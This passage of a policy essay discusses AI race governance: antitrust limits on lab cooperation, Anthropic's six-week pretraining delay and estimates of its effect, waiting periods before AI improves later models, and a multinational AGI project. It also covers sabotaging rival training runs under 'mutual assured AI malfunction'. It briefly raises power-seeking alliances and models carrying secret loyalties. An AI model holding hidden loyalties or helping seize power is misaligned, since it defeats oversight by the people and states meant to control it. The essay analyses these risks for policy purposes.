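The subscribers will have to show that the companies had an agreement. Companies that separately decide to do the same thing do not usually break competition law, even if each has read the others' announcements. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work.

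The threat of a lawsuit can do harm even if the companies would win. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of competition law may deter developers from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even where this would clearly benefit the public. A shorter version on Lawfare proposes legal safe harbours for responsible cooperation. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, has asked US agencies to make clear that companies may work together on matters such as standards and safety tests.

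There is little reason to forbid companies from telling each other about a dangerous flaw. An exemption for agreements about the pace of development is riskier. Established companies could use it to save money on research, keep prices high or shut out a newcomer, while claiming to act for safety. The exemption would also bring together the few people a power-seeking alliance would need. A government could reduce this danger by setting the pace itself, as SAFE would allow, or by requiring the companies to publish their agreements.

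Without such a law, the companies can show restraint only one at a time. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a group that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) earlier that month that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions". Anthropic has said that a pause would need the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted the company wanted to slow down at all.

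### What did Anthropic's delay achieve?

Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the delay of at least six weeks would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

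The AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The delay is short mainly because Anthropic's other research would continue. Staff could keep testing ideas and improving existing models, and the next pretraining run could use whatever they learned.

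Both men may be right, because they measure different things. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, but Lifland estimates that the world would gain only two or three days. A company therefore bears nearly all the burden of restraint and does little good unless others join in. Delay was not the main purpose, however, and the six weeks could be worth far more than three days if they prevented a theft of the weights or a serious fault in the model.

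Lifland is more hopeful about another of Amodei's ideas, a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days by law, and Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment. Lifland's median estimates for a rule that applies throughout the period of rapid progress are:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all office work |
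|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer period rest on the generous assumptions that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A waiting period is still attractive because it could reduce both dangers. It gives people time to test each model before it helps build the next, and it slows the feedback that might put one company far ahead of the others. But it would have to bind every leading developer, because if only the most careful one waited, a less careful one could overtake it.

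### A joint project or a threat of sabotage

Even a strict American law would not bind China. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants democratic governments to manage the pace, keep restricting chip exports and seek cooperation with China on safety. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead allows. He therefore thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If talks failed, he would have the United States continue development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

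Their disagreement depends on how much time alignment needs. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The United States could slow down alone and still be first if alignment needed only a few extra months of safety work, but no realistic lead would be long enough if it needed ten years.

The most complete form of cooperation would be a single international project. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a highly secure institution that would be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would reduce the number of developers to one and end the race, but the project would also be the most valuable target for anyone who wanted to seize power. Member states could protect themselves by requiring several countries to approve each large training run, and by inspecting one another's work for secret loyalties,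 which rival governments would have strong reasons to do carefully.

A ban would be hard to enforce while large numbers of chips are unaccounted for. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI have each estimated how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Based on those estimates, if somebody gathered all of these chips, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in three to five weeks. A treaty would need a register of existing chips as well as controls on new ones.

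States that do not trust one another enough for a treaty might rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by secretly damaging a training run and, if necessary, by attacking the data centre. Fear of sabotage would discourage every state from trying, so none would end up ruling the others.

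Concentration makes such threats possible, because a giant data centre is easy to find and hard to defend. But a threatened state has good reason to bury its chips or scatter them over many sites, which would also make them harder for peaceful inspectors to find. Rivals also might not know when to act. An intelligence explosion driven by better software could happen on chips that a company already owned, so satellite images might show nothing new. If fear of acting too late led to even a 5% chance of a mistaken attack each year, the chance of at least one such attack over ten years would be about 40%.

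Sabotage also works only against a builder that still needs its data centre. It could not recall an open-weight model or delete weights that a thief had already copied. If one nuclear power attacked another's computers, the attack itself, rather than AI, could cause a catastrophe.
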